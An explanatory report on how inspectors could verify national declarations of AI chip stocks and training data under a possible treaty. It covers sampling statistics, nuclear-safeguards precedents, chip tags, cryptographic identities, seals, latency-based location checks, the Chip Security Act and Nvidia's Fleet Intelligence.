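# Verifying declared AI chip stocks and training data by inspection and sampling

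## What an inspector has to establish

In arms control, verification means checking whether a party to an agreement does what it promised. An agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence would mainly require checks on the specialised chips companies use to train AI models and the data the models learn from. There is too much of both for inspectors to check every item. The practical approach is for the party under inspection (the host, which may be a state or a company) to submit a declaration, a formal statement of what it holds or did. An inspector then tests the declaration, in part by examining a small selection of the items it covers.

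A hypothetical state declares that it holds 100,000 AI chips and lists where each one is. It also declares that it used them for one training run, on 15 trillion tokens of text, and that the text contained no restricted biology data, such as laboratory protocols for making a virus spread more easily.

An AI chip is a processor built to do the large number of multiplications and additions that training requires. Nvidia's H100 is a common one, and analysts often add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Operators typically mount eight H100s in a server, stack several servers in a rack (a cabinet with its own power and cooling) and fill a data centre with rows of racks. At eight chips per server and four servers per rack, the declared stock fills 3,125 racks. Training data are the text, code or images that a developer runs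 through a model to adjust its internal numbers. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Fifteen trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion English words, which would take a person more than 80,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

### Correctness, completeness and composition

The case raises three questions. Correctness concerns whether the declared items are present and as described. If the list puts an H100 in the third slot of a certain server, an inspector who opens the server may find an empty slot, a dummy, an older chip or an altered H100. Each of these is a defect, meaning an item that does not match the declaration. Completeness concerns whether the host left anything out. It might have omitted 5,000 chips that a front company bought and that now run in an unmarked warehouse, or a second batch of text that went into the model after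 the declared one. Composition concerns what kinds of chips or data make up the total. "No restricted biology data" is a statement about composition, and so is a breakdown of the chip stock by model. The breakdown matters because 100,000 H100s provide far more computing power than 100,000 chips of which half are old and slow.

An inspector may have to establish three things to verify a single sentence in a declaration. If a state declares that it trained a model without restricted biology material, the inspector needs to know that the text on file is the text the training run used, that the run used nothing else, and that the text on file contains no restricted material. Reading a few thousand of the documents provides evidence only about the last of these.

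### What a random sample can reach

In a random sample, chance alone decides which items the inspector examines. In the simplest kind, every item is equally likely to be chosen. For example, an inspector could number the chips from 1 to 100,000 and have a computer draw 300 numbers. The host cannot tell beforehand which chips will be examined, so it cannot keep only those in order.

The detection probability is the chance that an inspection finds at least one defect when a violation of a stated size exists. If 1,000 of the listed chips are fakes, a sample of 300 includes at least one of them about 95 times in 100, although the inspector has touched only 0.3 percent of the stock. (That figure assumes that the inspector recognises a fake on sight, which is a large assumption.)

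A false alarm is a report of a defect that does not exist. If a scanner misreads one genuine chip in 1,000, a check of 300 genuine chips will produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. An inspector who treated every bad reading as proof of cheating would therefore accuse many honest hosts.

A confidence interval is a range of values for the whole that fits what the sample showed. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen documents are about biology, the best estimate for the whole data set is 2 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1.3 to 3.1 percent. The "95 percent" means that if inspectors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true share.

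An inspector can check correctness and composition by sampling because the evidence is in the listed items. A sample can refute a declaration that a data set contains no restricted biology, and it can put an upper limit on the violation, but it cannot confirm the declaration. If the inspector reads 1,000 random documents and finds no restricted biology, the result is still consistent with up to 0.3 percent of the documents being restricted. If the documents are of equal length, that would be 45 billion tokens.

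Completeness is different in kind. A chip that is not on the list has no chance of selection, however large the sample. Suppose that the state either hides nothing or hides 50,000 chips, and that the list itself is in equally good order either way. Every possible result of the sample then has the same probability under both hypotheses:

P(result | 0 hidden) / P(result | 50,000 hidden) = 1

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by this ratio, so the inspection leaves the inspector's odds unchanged. Examining all 100,000 chips instead of 300 would not change them either.

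A clean list is at most weak evidence that a host is honest. Careless cheats tend to make errors in their lists, but a host that hides chips in a warehouse has a strong reason to keep the declared ones in perfect order. This is especially true of a covert adversary, which cheats only where it expects to keep appearing compliant.

An inspector can draw the sample from a list other than the host's declaration. The lot is the whole set of items about which a sample supports a conclusion, and the declaration is only one possible lot. For example, an inspector could pick serial numbers at random from a manufacturer's sales records and look for each one in the declaration. Chips that the host left out would then start to show up as missing entries. This works only to the extent that the sales records are complete and the serial numbers are hard to move from one chip to another.

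### What happened in nuclear arms control

The difference between correctness and completeness has mattered in practice for nuclear safeguards, the inspections meant to keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews this history for lessons about AI. Under the nonproliferation treaties, states declare the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then visit the declared facilities, measure the material, compare the buildings with the declared layout and keep the sites under surveillance.

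The IAEA's standard arrangements, the Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements, concentrated on declared facilities, especially before the 1990s, and Baker finds that they repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Inspectors could have accounted for every gram of declared material in such a country and still missed the weapons programme, because it was elsewhere. In all of these cases, Baker adds, the programme came to light or was abandoned before the state had a weapon.

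Iraq led governments to strengthen the system by adding access and information from outside the declaration. Under agreements called Additional Protocols, states also declare certain non-nuclear sites, such as those next to nuclear facilities, and it is politically much easier to inspect a suspect location. Leads come partly from the IAEA's own analysis and partly from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites and share tips if they choose to.

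The other treaties in Baker's review combine declarations and checks differently. Some agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) had the parties report the number, types and locations of their treaty-limited weapons. Each side then checked the other's reports by satellite and through on-site inspections that mostly involved simple measurement. This is probably the nearest precedent for a chip count, since chips are also discrete objects that an inspector can see in person. Bans on nuclear tests depend much less on declarations. Sensors, including an international network of 300 stations, detect the acoustic waves and airborne particles from an explosion wherever it happens. This comes close to measuring completeness directly, but it wouldn't work for training runs, which don't produce shock waves.

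Baker's overall finding is favourable. The strongest widely used system in each of the three categories has had no known major failure, and these systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations that they faced. But the record cannot include violations that nobody discovered, so the completeness problem applies to the record too. Detecting every one of a few attempts is also weak evidence about the underlying detection rate. If there had been five attempts, each with the same independent chance of detection, detecting all five would still be consistent with a detection probability as low as 55 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The weaker system's failures are firmer evidence, because we know that they happened and how.

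### What the proposals would have states declare

The most detailed of the AI proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a run. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, so developers would in effect have to declare them in advance. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

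Scher and colleagues list mandatory reporting as one of many ways to find the chips. The others include supply chain tracking, state intelligence, power consumption monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspect sites that the host did not offer for inspection. They therefore assume that some hosts will file incomplete reports.

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a well-run job might achieve half of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would need 23 days. So if the state in the invented case declared its 100,000 chips accurately but hid another 1,000, an omission of one percent, the hidden chips could carry out a prohibited run in under a month. The declared chips could do the same in less than six hours, so a correct count is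 not enough, and the draft also has inspectors monitor what those chips are doing.

Baker considers a narrower subject, rules on large-scale training that inspectors would verify through mechanisms built into the chips. States might have to disclose where their data centres are, which is sensitive, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the two superpowers told each other where they based nuclear weapons. An appendix on verifying chip accounts distinguishes three kinds of cheating: getting chips to undeclared locations, running them there, and tampering with chips at known locations. The first two concern the completeness of the declaration. Baker roughly estimates that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those states already accept for nuclear nonproliferation, provided that the rules cover only compute-intensive development in data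 centres and that ordinary consumer chips can't be used to get round them.

That optimism depends on someone first developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the software and data on them, and on governments setting up an initial, incomplete system that they can extend quickly once they want to. Baker also notes that states are likely to be less willing to accept the burden of verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while AI security remains a relatively low priority.

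The biology clause of the invented declaration fits neither scheme neatly. A FLOP threshold does not cover the data a model is trained on. One of Baker's example rules is closer to the clause, since it would require developers of models for autonomous weapons to train them with certain safety measures. An inspector could verify compliance with such a rule only with evidence about how a particular training run was carried out, which a chip count does not provide.

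Arms-control specialists have joined AI researchers in studying verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and many partner institutions, has co-authors from MIRI, Harvard's Belfer Center and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no treaty limits AI chips. The United States uses its own export rules to restrict which chips China may buy. The US Commerce Department tightened those rules on 16 November, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rented chips would also complicate any future declaration. A chip in one country, with an owner in a second and a user in a third, could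 appear on several lists or on none unless a treaty settled who has to declare it. The question is not currently under discussion. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that export controls on chips were not part of the AI talks with China, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

The talks between the US and China have set up regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and produced an agreement to establish a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements that both governments issued after the September summit in Washington. The two statements describe these commitments in almost the same words, though the American version refers to "super intelligence" instead of AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on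 AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare practices for testing advanced models before release.

President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Trump afterwards announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but 

KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that no details followed about their content or timing. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding, and reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

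An incident channel is similar to a declaration but more limited. Each government would tell the other about certain events, and nobody would check whether it had reported everything. Even for this, technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in the same article that the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can support.

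Experts outside government have gone somewhat further. In September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both participants in a long-running unofficial US-China dialogue, published recommendations that neither government has endorsed. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, these include red lines around nuclear command systems, human control over consequential cyberattacks and a military hotline. A chip inventory would do little to verify such rules about conduct. But Jiang's request for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" also applies to chip declarations. He worries that the two countries could use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy, and two states would have the same problem if they declared their "AI chips" without first agreeing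 on what counts as one.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how goals for AI governance can become concrete claims that another party can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take further research and testing.

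## Building a chip inventory that can be checked

Before two governments can compare chip declarations, they have to agree on what counts as one chip, because the hardware comes in nested units. A die is a piece of silicon that carries the processing circuits. The manufacturer joins one or more dies to stacks of memory in a sealed package. It then mounts the package on a module, a circuit board that also regulates the package's power. Modules go into servers, which go into racks.

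### What to count and how to keep count

Racks are the easiest unit to count. The hypothetical state with 100,000 chips has 3,125 racks, and an inspector could walk past them all in a day or two. But a rack with half its modules missing can look much like a full one. Dies are the hardest unit to count, since nobody can see them without ruining the package. Counting them also makes honest mistakes likely. In 2025 Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL144 rack, named for its 144 dies, and by 2026 it had renamed it NVL72, for its 72 packages. If the host counted packages and the inspector counted dies, half the stock would seem to be missing from the declaration.

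The chip package is probably the best unit for the inventory to count. A technician can't split it or exchange its parts, and it holds nearly all of the computing value. The inventory can then list the server and rack where each package is installed.

The parties also need a performance threshold above which a package counts, and chipmakers can design around a badly chosen one. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of data transfer to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which stayed under the transfer limit and remained useful for training. A year later the government dropped that limit and added one on performance per unit of chip area, so that designers couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a large chip into several small ones. A lower threshold leaves less room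 for such designs, but it takes in consumer hardware, and nobody could keep an inventory of every gaming PC. The American performance limit already covers the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers.

A treaty could avoid this problem by setting one threshold per chip and another per site. Hosts would list every package above a certain performance, wherever it was, and weaker chips only where a site held enough of them to exceed its threshold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already adds chips up this way when it caps unmonitored holdings at 16 H100-equivalents.

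Each package gets one line in the list, with its identifier, model, owner, operator and position down to the slot in the server. Without the position, an inspector who draws line 48,213 can't find the package to check it.

The inspector then checks the list in a baseline count to establish the stock on a stated day. The host can gain by declaring too many chips as well as too few. If 2,000 of the 100,000 entries belong to broken or imaginary chips, the host can later use those entries for smuggled chips, which will then look legal. So the inspector should see a sample of the chips running as well as check their labels.

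From then on the registry works like a ledger:

stock today = baseline + arrivals − departures − chips destroyed

The sender and receiver each report every transfer, so a chip that leaves one site and never reaches the next has a report from the sender but none from the receiver. These reports form the chip's chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held it and where.

The ledger is most vulnerable to false reports of chip failure. Suppose that 4 percent of the state's 100,000 chips fail each year and the host reports 5 percent. Outsiders wouldn't find the difference suspicious, but the host could remove 1,000 working chips from the ledger in a year, enough for a prohibited training run. The host therefore has to hand over each dead package, and the inspector has to watch its destruction. Because the inspector can't identify a dead chip electronically, the package also needs a mark that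 the host can't transfer to a dummy.

### From a limit to a ban on untagged items

A ledger is only useful if each line can be tied to one physical object. Fetter and Garwin, in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989), worked through this problem for soldiers, tanks and missiles. They point out that a complete ban on a weapon is easier to verify than a limit on its number, because a single sighting proves that a ban was violated but is little evidence by itself that a limit was exceeded. Suppose an inspector finds thirty missiles at one site in January, forty at a second in June and fifty at a third in December. There could be 120 missiles, or only fifty that were moved between sites. To find out, inspectors would have to visit every site at once.

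One way to verify a treaty limit on weapons is to issue exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons. Any weapon without a valid tag, wherever it is found, is then prima facie evidence of a violation. The inspector doesn't need to know the total number of weapons or where the others are. The same reasoning works for a chip declaration without a cap. If the host says that its list is complete, one unlisted chip shows that the list is false.

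Fetter and Garwin give three ingredients for a tagging system: as many tags as allowed items, a way of tying each tag to one particular item, and a procedure for checking that a tag is authentic. A year later, their *Tags* (1990) showed how much detection depends on authenticity. In their example, a host is allowed 20,000 tanks at 50 sites but adds 10 percent more and paints duplicate numbers on the extra ones. Inspectors visit two random sites a week and look at a tenth of the tanks there. They catch the host only if they see both tanks with the same number, which happens in about 1.4 percent of inspections, so the chance of detection after a year is only about 50 percent. If the tags can't be copied, the extra tanks have no valid tags and inspectors need to find only one of them, so one visit to one site has a 98 percent chance of exposing the violation.

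The difference is even larger for chips. Suppose that the state runs 5,000 extra chips among its 100,000 listed ones and marks them with copies of valid serial numbers. An inspector picks 300 of the 105,000 occupied slots at random. The expected number of matching pairs in the sample is

5,000 × (300 / 105,000)² ≈ 0.04

so the inspector catches the duplication about 4 percent of the time. With tags that the host can't copy, the chance of missing all the extra chips is (100/105)³⁰⁰, which is less than one in a million. An inspector who read all 105,000 serial numbers would of course find every duplicate, and a computer could compare them in seconds. But if the host's own software collects the numbers, the host can have it leave the duplicates out.

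The tag also has to be on the right part. Fetter and Garwin warn that a permanent tag on a tank's fender achieves little, because the host can unbolt the fender and use it to move one tank after another into a secret warehouse. They suggest tagging the turret, which is hard to remove and represents much of the tank's value. The chassis of an AI server is like the fender, because technicians can replace all eight modules inside it and keep the tagged chassis. The package is like the turret, which is another reason to make it the unit of the count.

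Tags don't determine which items count as controlled. Fetter and Garwin imagine an inspector who meets an untagged armed man in uniform and is told he is a policeman. A host could similarly describe an untagged processor as an engineering sample or a graphics card.

Tags keep hidden items away from declared ones, but they don't reveal a hidden stockpile. The host therefore needs a second, secret system for production, storage, testing, repair and training, which Fetter and Garwin expected to make cheating expensive and likely to leak. This argument is weaker for chips, because a hidden missile force needs trained crews and flight tests that satellites can see, while hidden chips need electricity, cooling and a few technicians who could have learned the job at a declared data centre.

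Fetter and Garwin also doubted that an inspector would ever find the untagged missile. A host that knew it was there would delay or refuse the visit. The evidence would then be the refusal, or trucks leaving the site beforehand, and they worried that the world might by then accept only a missing tag as proof.

### Identifiers, keys and seals for chips

The simplest tag for a chip is a serial number engraved on the package or printed on a label. Anyone with a laser engraver can copy an engraved number, and a label is easy to move to another server, but the numbers still help inspectors find items. Fetter and Garwin recommend combining a simple number, which inspectors can read on every item, with a detailed check of a small fraction of the items. Their example of a detailed check is the "glint" tag from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, a layer of glitter paint over the serial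 number that a camera photographs under light from several angles. The tag is secure even if the host knows the pattern, because it is difficult to arrange thousands of flakes in the same way twice.

The chipmaker can also store an identity number inside each chip by burning microscopic fuses in the die during manufacture. The number is permanent, software can read it, and it can't be moved to another chip without moving the die. But it is easy to copy, because it is not secret and the host's software can report any number.

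A secret key is a much stronger form of identification. The chipmaker puts a private cryptographic key into the die and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. Replaying an old signature fails because the random number is different each time. To copy the chip's identity, the host has to extract the private key, perhaps by opening the package and probing the circuits or by measuring tiny variations in power use. The host could also steal the chipmaker's signing key and certify chips that don't exist. Fetter and Garwin's 1990 electronic tag used a simpler version of the same principle. It held a series of secret numbers, gave out one at each reading and then erased it.

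A valid signature proves that a genuine chip responded, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in the slot in front of the inspector. The host can put a dummy in the slot and forward the inspector's random number over a network to the real chip in another city. Fetter and Garwin call this spoofing. An inspector on site can prevent it by disconnecting the server from the network and plugging in a trusted reader.

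Inspectors also have to trust the company that issues the certificates. An American inspector might trust Nvidia's, but a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would have to consider that Nvidia could have made two chips with the same key at the US government's request. An American inspector would have the same problem with Huawei's chips in a Chinese data centre.

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, partly avoids this dependence on the chipmaker. It is a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing differences. When a memory chip powers up, for instance, each cell tends to settle at 0 or 1 depending on tiny imbalances between its transistors, so the start-up pattern works as a fingerprint. An inspector could record each chip's responses at the baseline count and compare them with later readings. To clone a chip, the host would have to reproduce those imbalances, which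 even the manufacturer can't do on purpose.

Imitating the behaviour of a physical unclonable function (PUF) is sometimes easier than copying its circuit. Researchers have broken some PUF designs by recording thousands of responses and training a model to predict the rest. Heat and age also change a few of the response bits, so the inspector has to allow some mismatch. The response usually reaches the inspector through hardware that the host controls, so the host can also spoof it over a network unless the inspector controls the connection.

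Tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened an enclosure since the last inspection, but they don't identify the chips inside. An inspector who checks the eight chips in a server and then seals it doesn't need to check them again at the next visit if the seal is intact. The host can defeat a seal by replacing it with a convincing copy or by getting into the enclosure without disturbing it. Fetter and Garwin note that tags and seals don't need to be impossible to remove, as long as removal leaves an obvious trace.

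Seals are awkward to use in a data centre because each repair breaks one. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, a site with 100,000 chips will have nearly 100 failures a week. Fetter and Garwin describe a mesh for sealing missile canisters, made from one continuous optical fibre. Technicians can reach small parts through the mesh, but cutting it to remove the missile interrupts a light beam. A server seal could similarly enclose the AI modules and leave fans, cables and power supplies accessible.

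The cost looks manageable. Fetter and Garwin thought tags might acceptably cost a few percent of the weapons' price. An H100 costs about $30,000, so 2 percent would be $600 a chip, enough to pay for elaborate seals as well as a signature check.

### Buddy tags

Some hosts will refuse to let a foreign device touch their hardware. The buddy tag, an idea Sandia developed for nuclear weapons around the end of the Cold War, avoids this problem because it stays near the item without being attached. The host receives one tag for each permitted item and stores the tags at the same site as the items. When inspectors arrive at short notice, the host has to produce a tag for every item there within a fixed time. Each tag contains a motion sensor that records recent movement, so the host can't rush tags over from another site once it hears of the visit.

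A data hall with 250 permitted racks would have 250 buddy tags, perhaps in a cabinet by the door. If inspectors count 260 racks, ten are illegal. The inspectors can establish this without opening a server or learning which customer uses it. Buddy tags suit older chips without reliable electronic identities, and military sites where the host would reject anything more intrusive.

Because unattached tags don't belong to particular items, inspectors have to count everything at the site, whereas with attached tags they could check a sample. The tags also don't show whether the host has replaced the chips in a rack with faster ones. The sensor stops the host from bringing tags in but not from taking surplus racks out, so someone has to watch the exits from the moment an inspection is announced.

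### Checking location by signal delay

A chip with a secret key can also provide evidence of its location from a distance. A server at a known place, the landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed response takes to come back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes T milliseconds, the chip is at most

distance = 200 × T / 2 = 100 × T kilometres

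from the landmark. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 150 × T, because radio links are faster than fibre.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a response from a chip after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then within 400 kilometres, or 600 if we cautiously assume the signal travels at the speed of light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so even at that speed a response from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A host can add delay but can't remove it, so a fast response rules out China. A slow response doesn't establish where the chip is, since network congestion may have caused the delay. Each landmark's measurement puts the chip within a circle, and using several landmarks narrows its location to the area where the circles overlap.

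The test locates whatever device holds the key. If the host has extracted the key, a small device in Singapore could sign on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. The result also applies only to the moment of the test, though a chip that responds quickly every day can't have moved far between tests. A chip with no network connection doesn't respond, and anyone who wants to hide a chip will keep it offline.

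Knowing that a chip is somewhere near Singapore may be enough for export control, but it is much less useful for a treaty inventory. A state hiding chips on its own territory could keep them a few kilometres from the declared site, where the delay would be almost the same. The test could show inspectors that a declared chip has left the region, but they would still have to visit the site to confirm that the chip is in its declared slot.

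### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own scheme

The closest thing to a chip registry now under way comes from American efforts to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to China or other restricted destinations. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a version that doesn't require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

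Under the committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, hardware or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Companies would have to report signs of tampering and any failure of a mechanism to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The text also lets the department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip but doesn't require it to. Rehman would make that record compulsory, partly because a future treaty could use it. This reason is sensible, since the record would be a partial registry.

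The bill is close to becoming law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on the latest one at the time of the report.

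The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

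Two and a half weeks later, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery.

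Nvidia described the mechanism in a technical post in May. The customer installs a program on each server to collect measurements from its chips. Each chip signs its measurements with its own certificate, and an Nvidia service compares them with the values expected of a genuine, unaltered chip. This check can run daily or on demand, but only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can monitor chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but it does not run the signed check on them, so it could not authenticate any of the 100,000 H100s in the hypothetical declaration.

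It is less clear how Nvidia's system establishes location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses communication delay, but Nvidia's technical post does not mention delay and describes zones in which customers enrol their machines. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has given neither a start date nor the exact method of checking location. If the location were only what the customer entered at enrolment, it would be another declaration that needs checking.

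Nvidia's scheme was designed for cooperative customers and would need changes before a rival state could rely on it. The host installs the program and can leave it off any machine. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that an earlier, voluntary version could only observe. Nvidia therefore could not have switched off a smuggled chip even after finding it. The program also sends Nvidia data on power use and activity, which could reveal when a large training run is under way. Few governments would accept disclosing that much to a foreign company, and Fetter and Garwin wanted tags to disclose only what verification requires.

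False alarms could also hide swapped chips. If outdated firmware caused 2 percent of 100,000 chips to fail a daily check, inspectors would face 2,000 false alarms a day, and 50 swapped chips would be hard to spot among them. Fetter and Garwin foresaw that a host might deliberately raise the rate of false alarms before moving illegal weapons.

### Chips sold before any registry

Nvidia and its competitors have already sold millions of AI chips with no treaty registry to record them. Some have changed hands several times, and smugglers have taken some to countries where no official record places them. The Chip Security Act would do little about chips already sold. The committee's version applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would cover a chip that has been in the same foreign data centre since 2024 only if the chip moved. It would not cover chips that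 stay in the United States.

A treaty would therefore need a registration period, during which owners list their chips and inspectors do the baseline count. An unregistered chip would be evidence of a violation only after the deadline. The parties would probably have to promise not to punish past smuggling, or a company that bought H100s illegally would have good reason to leave them off the list. The United States may find that hard to accept, because it would be overlooking breaches of its own export rules. Inspectors could compare the resulting list with factory output records.

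Owners also need a reason to register. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia who would gladly adopt the software if it helped his customers get approval for new chips. Governments could also make registration a condition for repairs, warranties and spare parts. Fetter and Garwin proposed something similar for missiles. Tag readers at the gates of every known repair facility would prevent untagged weapons from being serviced there.

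Older chips would need different tags from new ones. The H100, a Hopper chip, has a built-in key that Nvidia introduced for confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. Fleet Intelligence's limit on Hopper may therefore be in the software, and an update might remove it. For chips without a usable key, inspectors could photograph a patch of glitter epoxy on the package during the baseline count, seal the server, or fall back on buddy tags.

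If a state's computing capacity doubles every year and every new chip enters the registry at the factory, chips that predate the registry will provide only an eighth of the total capacity after three years. But a thousand hidden H100s can still complete a 10^24 FLOP run, however many registered chips the state has. They remain a concern until they wear out or a run of that size is no longer worth hiding.

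## How many chips to inspect

The hypothetical state's registry lists 100,000 chips and the position of each. The number an inspector has to check depends on how large a violation the inspection is meant to find and how much risk of missing it the parties will accept.

### The chance of missing every defect

Let N be the number of chips in the lot, d the number of defects among them and n the number of chips in the sample. Suppose for now that a defect is an empty slot, which no inspector could overlook. The inspector draws without replacement, so a chip that has come up once can't come up again. The first draw misses the defects with probability (N − d)/N. If it does, there is one sound chip fewer to draw, and the second draw misses with probability (N − d − 1)/(N − 1). Over n draws:

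P(miss) = (N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

This is the hypergeometric calculation. It is exact, but it is awkward for planning, because n is the unknown and also the number of factors. It is easier to follow the defects than the draws. The first defect stays out of the sample with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, the second stays out with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all d of them:

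P(miss) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

The two products are equal. As long as d is small compared with the number of unchecked chips, every factor in the second one is close to 1 − n/N, so the whole product is close to (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing all the defects, and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The true factors after the first are all slightly smaller than 1 − n/N, so the approximation overestimates the number of checks needed. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are missing and β is 0.05, the approximation gives 300 checks, and the exact answer is 298. If only 10 are missing, it gives about 25,900. If only one is missing, an inspector would have to check 95,000 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

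Nuclear inspectors have used this arithmetic for decades. *A Formula for Determining Sample Size in Hypergeometric Sampling*, a technical report in the US Department of Energy's archive, includes long tables of a factor with the same form as 1 − β^(1/d), so that inspectors didn't have to calculate the roots by hand. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, noted that the formula commonly used at the IAEA assumes that every item contains the same weight of material, which is rarely exactly true. A similar assumption fails for chips, because one new chip can do as much computation as several old ones.

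Approximations are least reliable in small lots. Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, warns that the approximations in use can give too many checks or too few, and provides exact tables for lots of up to 15,000 items. For a server room with 20 chips, two of them missing, the exact calculation and the approximation above both give 16 checks. A common alternative, which treats each draw as if the inspector had put the previous chip back, gives 29, more than the number of chips in the room. In a lot of 100,000, the two approximations nearly agree.

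### How large a violation to look for

When d is large, the formula simplifies to

n ≈ ln(1/β) × N/d

and ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3. The sample therefore has to be about three divided by the defective share. If 1 percent of the chips are missing, each draw has a one in a hundred chance of finding an empty slot, whether the lot has ten thousand chips or ten million. A larger lot needs a larger sample only if the number of defects doesn't grow with it.

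| Chips in the lot | Checks needed if 1 percent are missing | Checks needed if 1,000 are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 296 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 300 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 2,992 |
| 10,000,000 | 300 | 29,913 |

The last column is the relevant one for a treaty, because a thousand H100s are enough for a prohibited run no matter how many other chips their owner has. A standard of "no more than 1 percent missing" would allow a state with ten million chips to have 100,000 missing.

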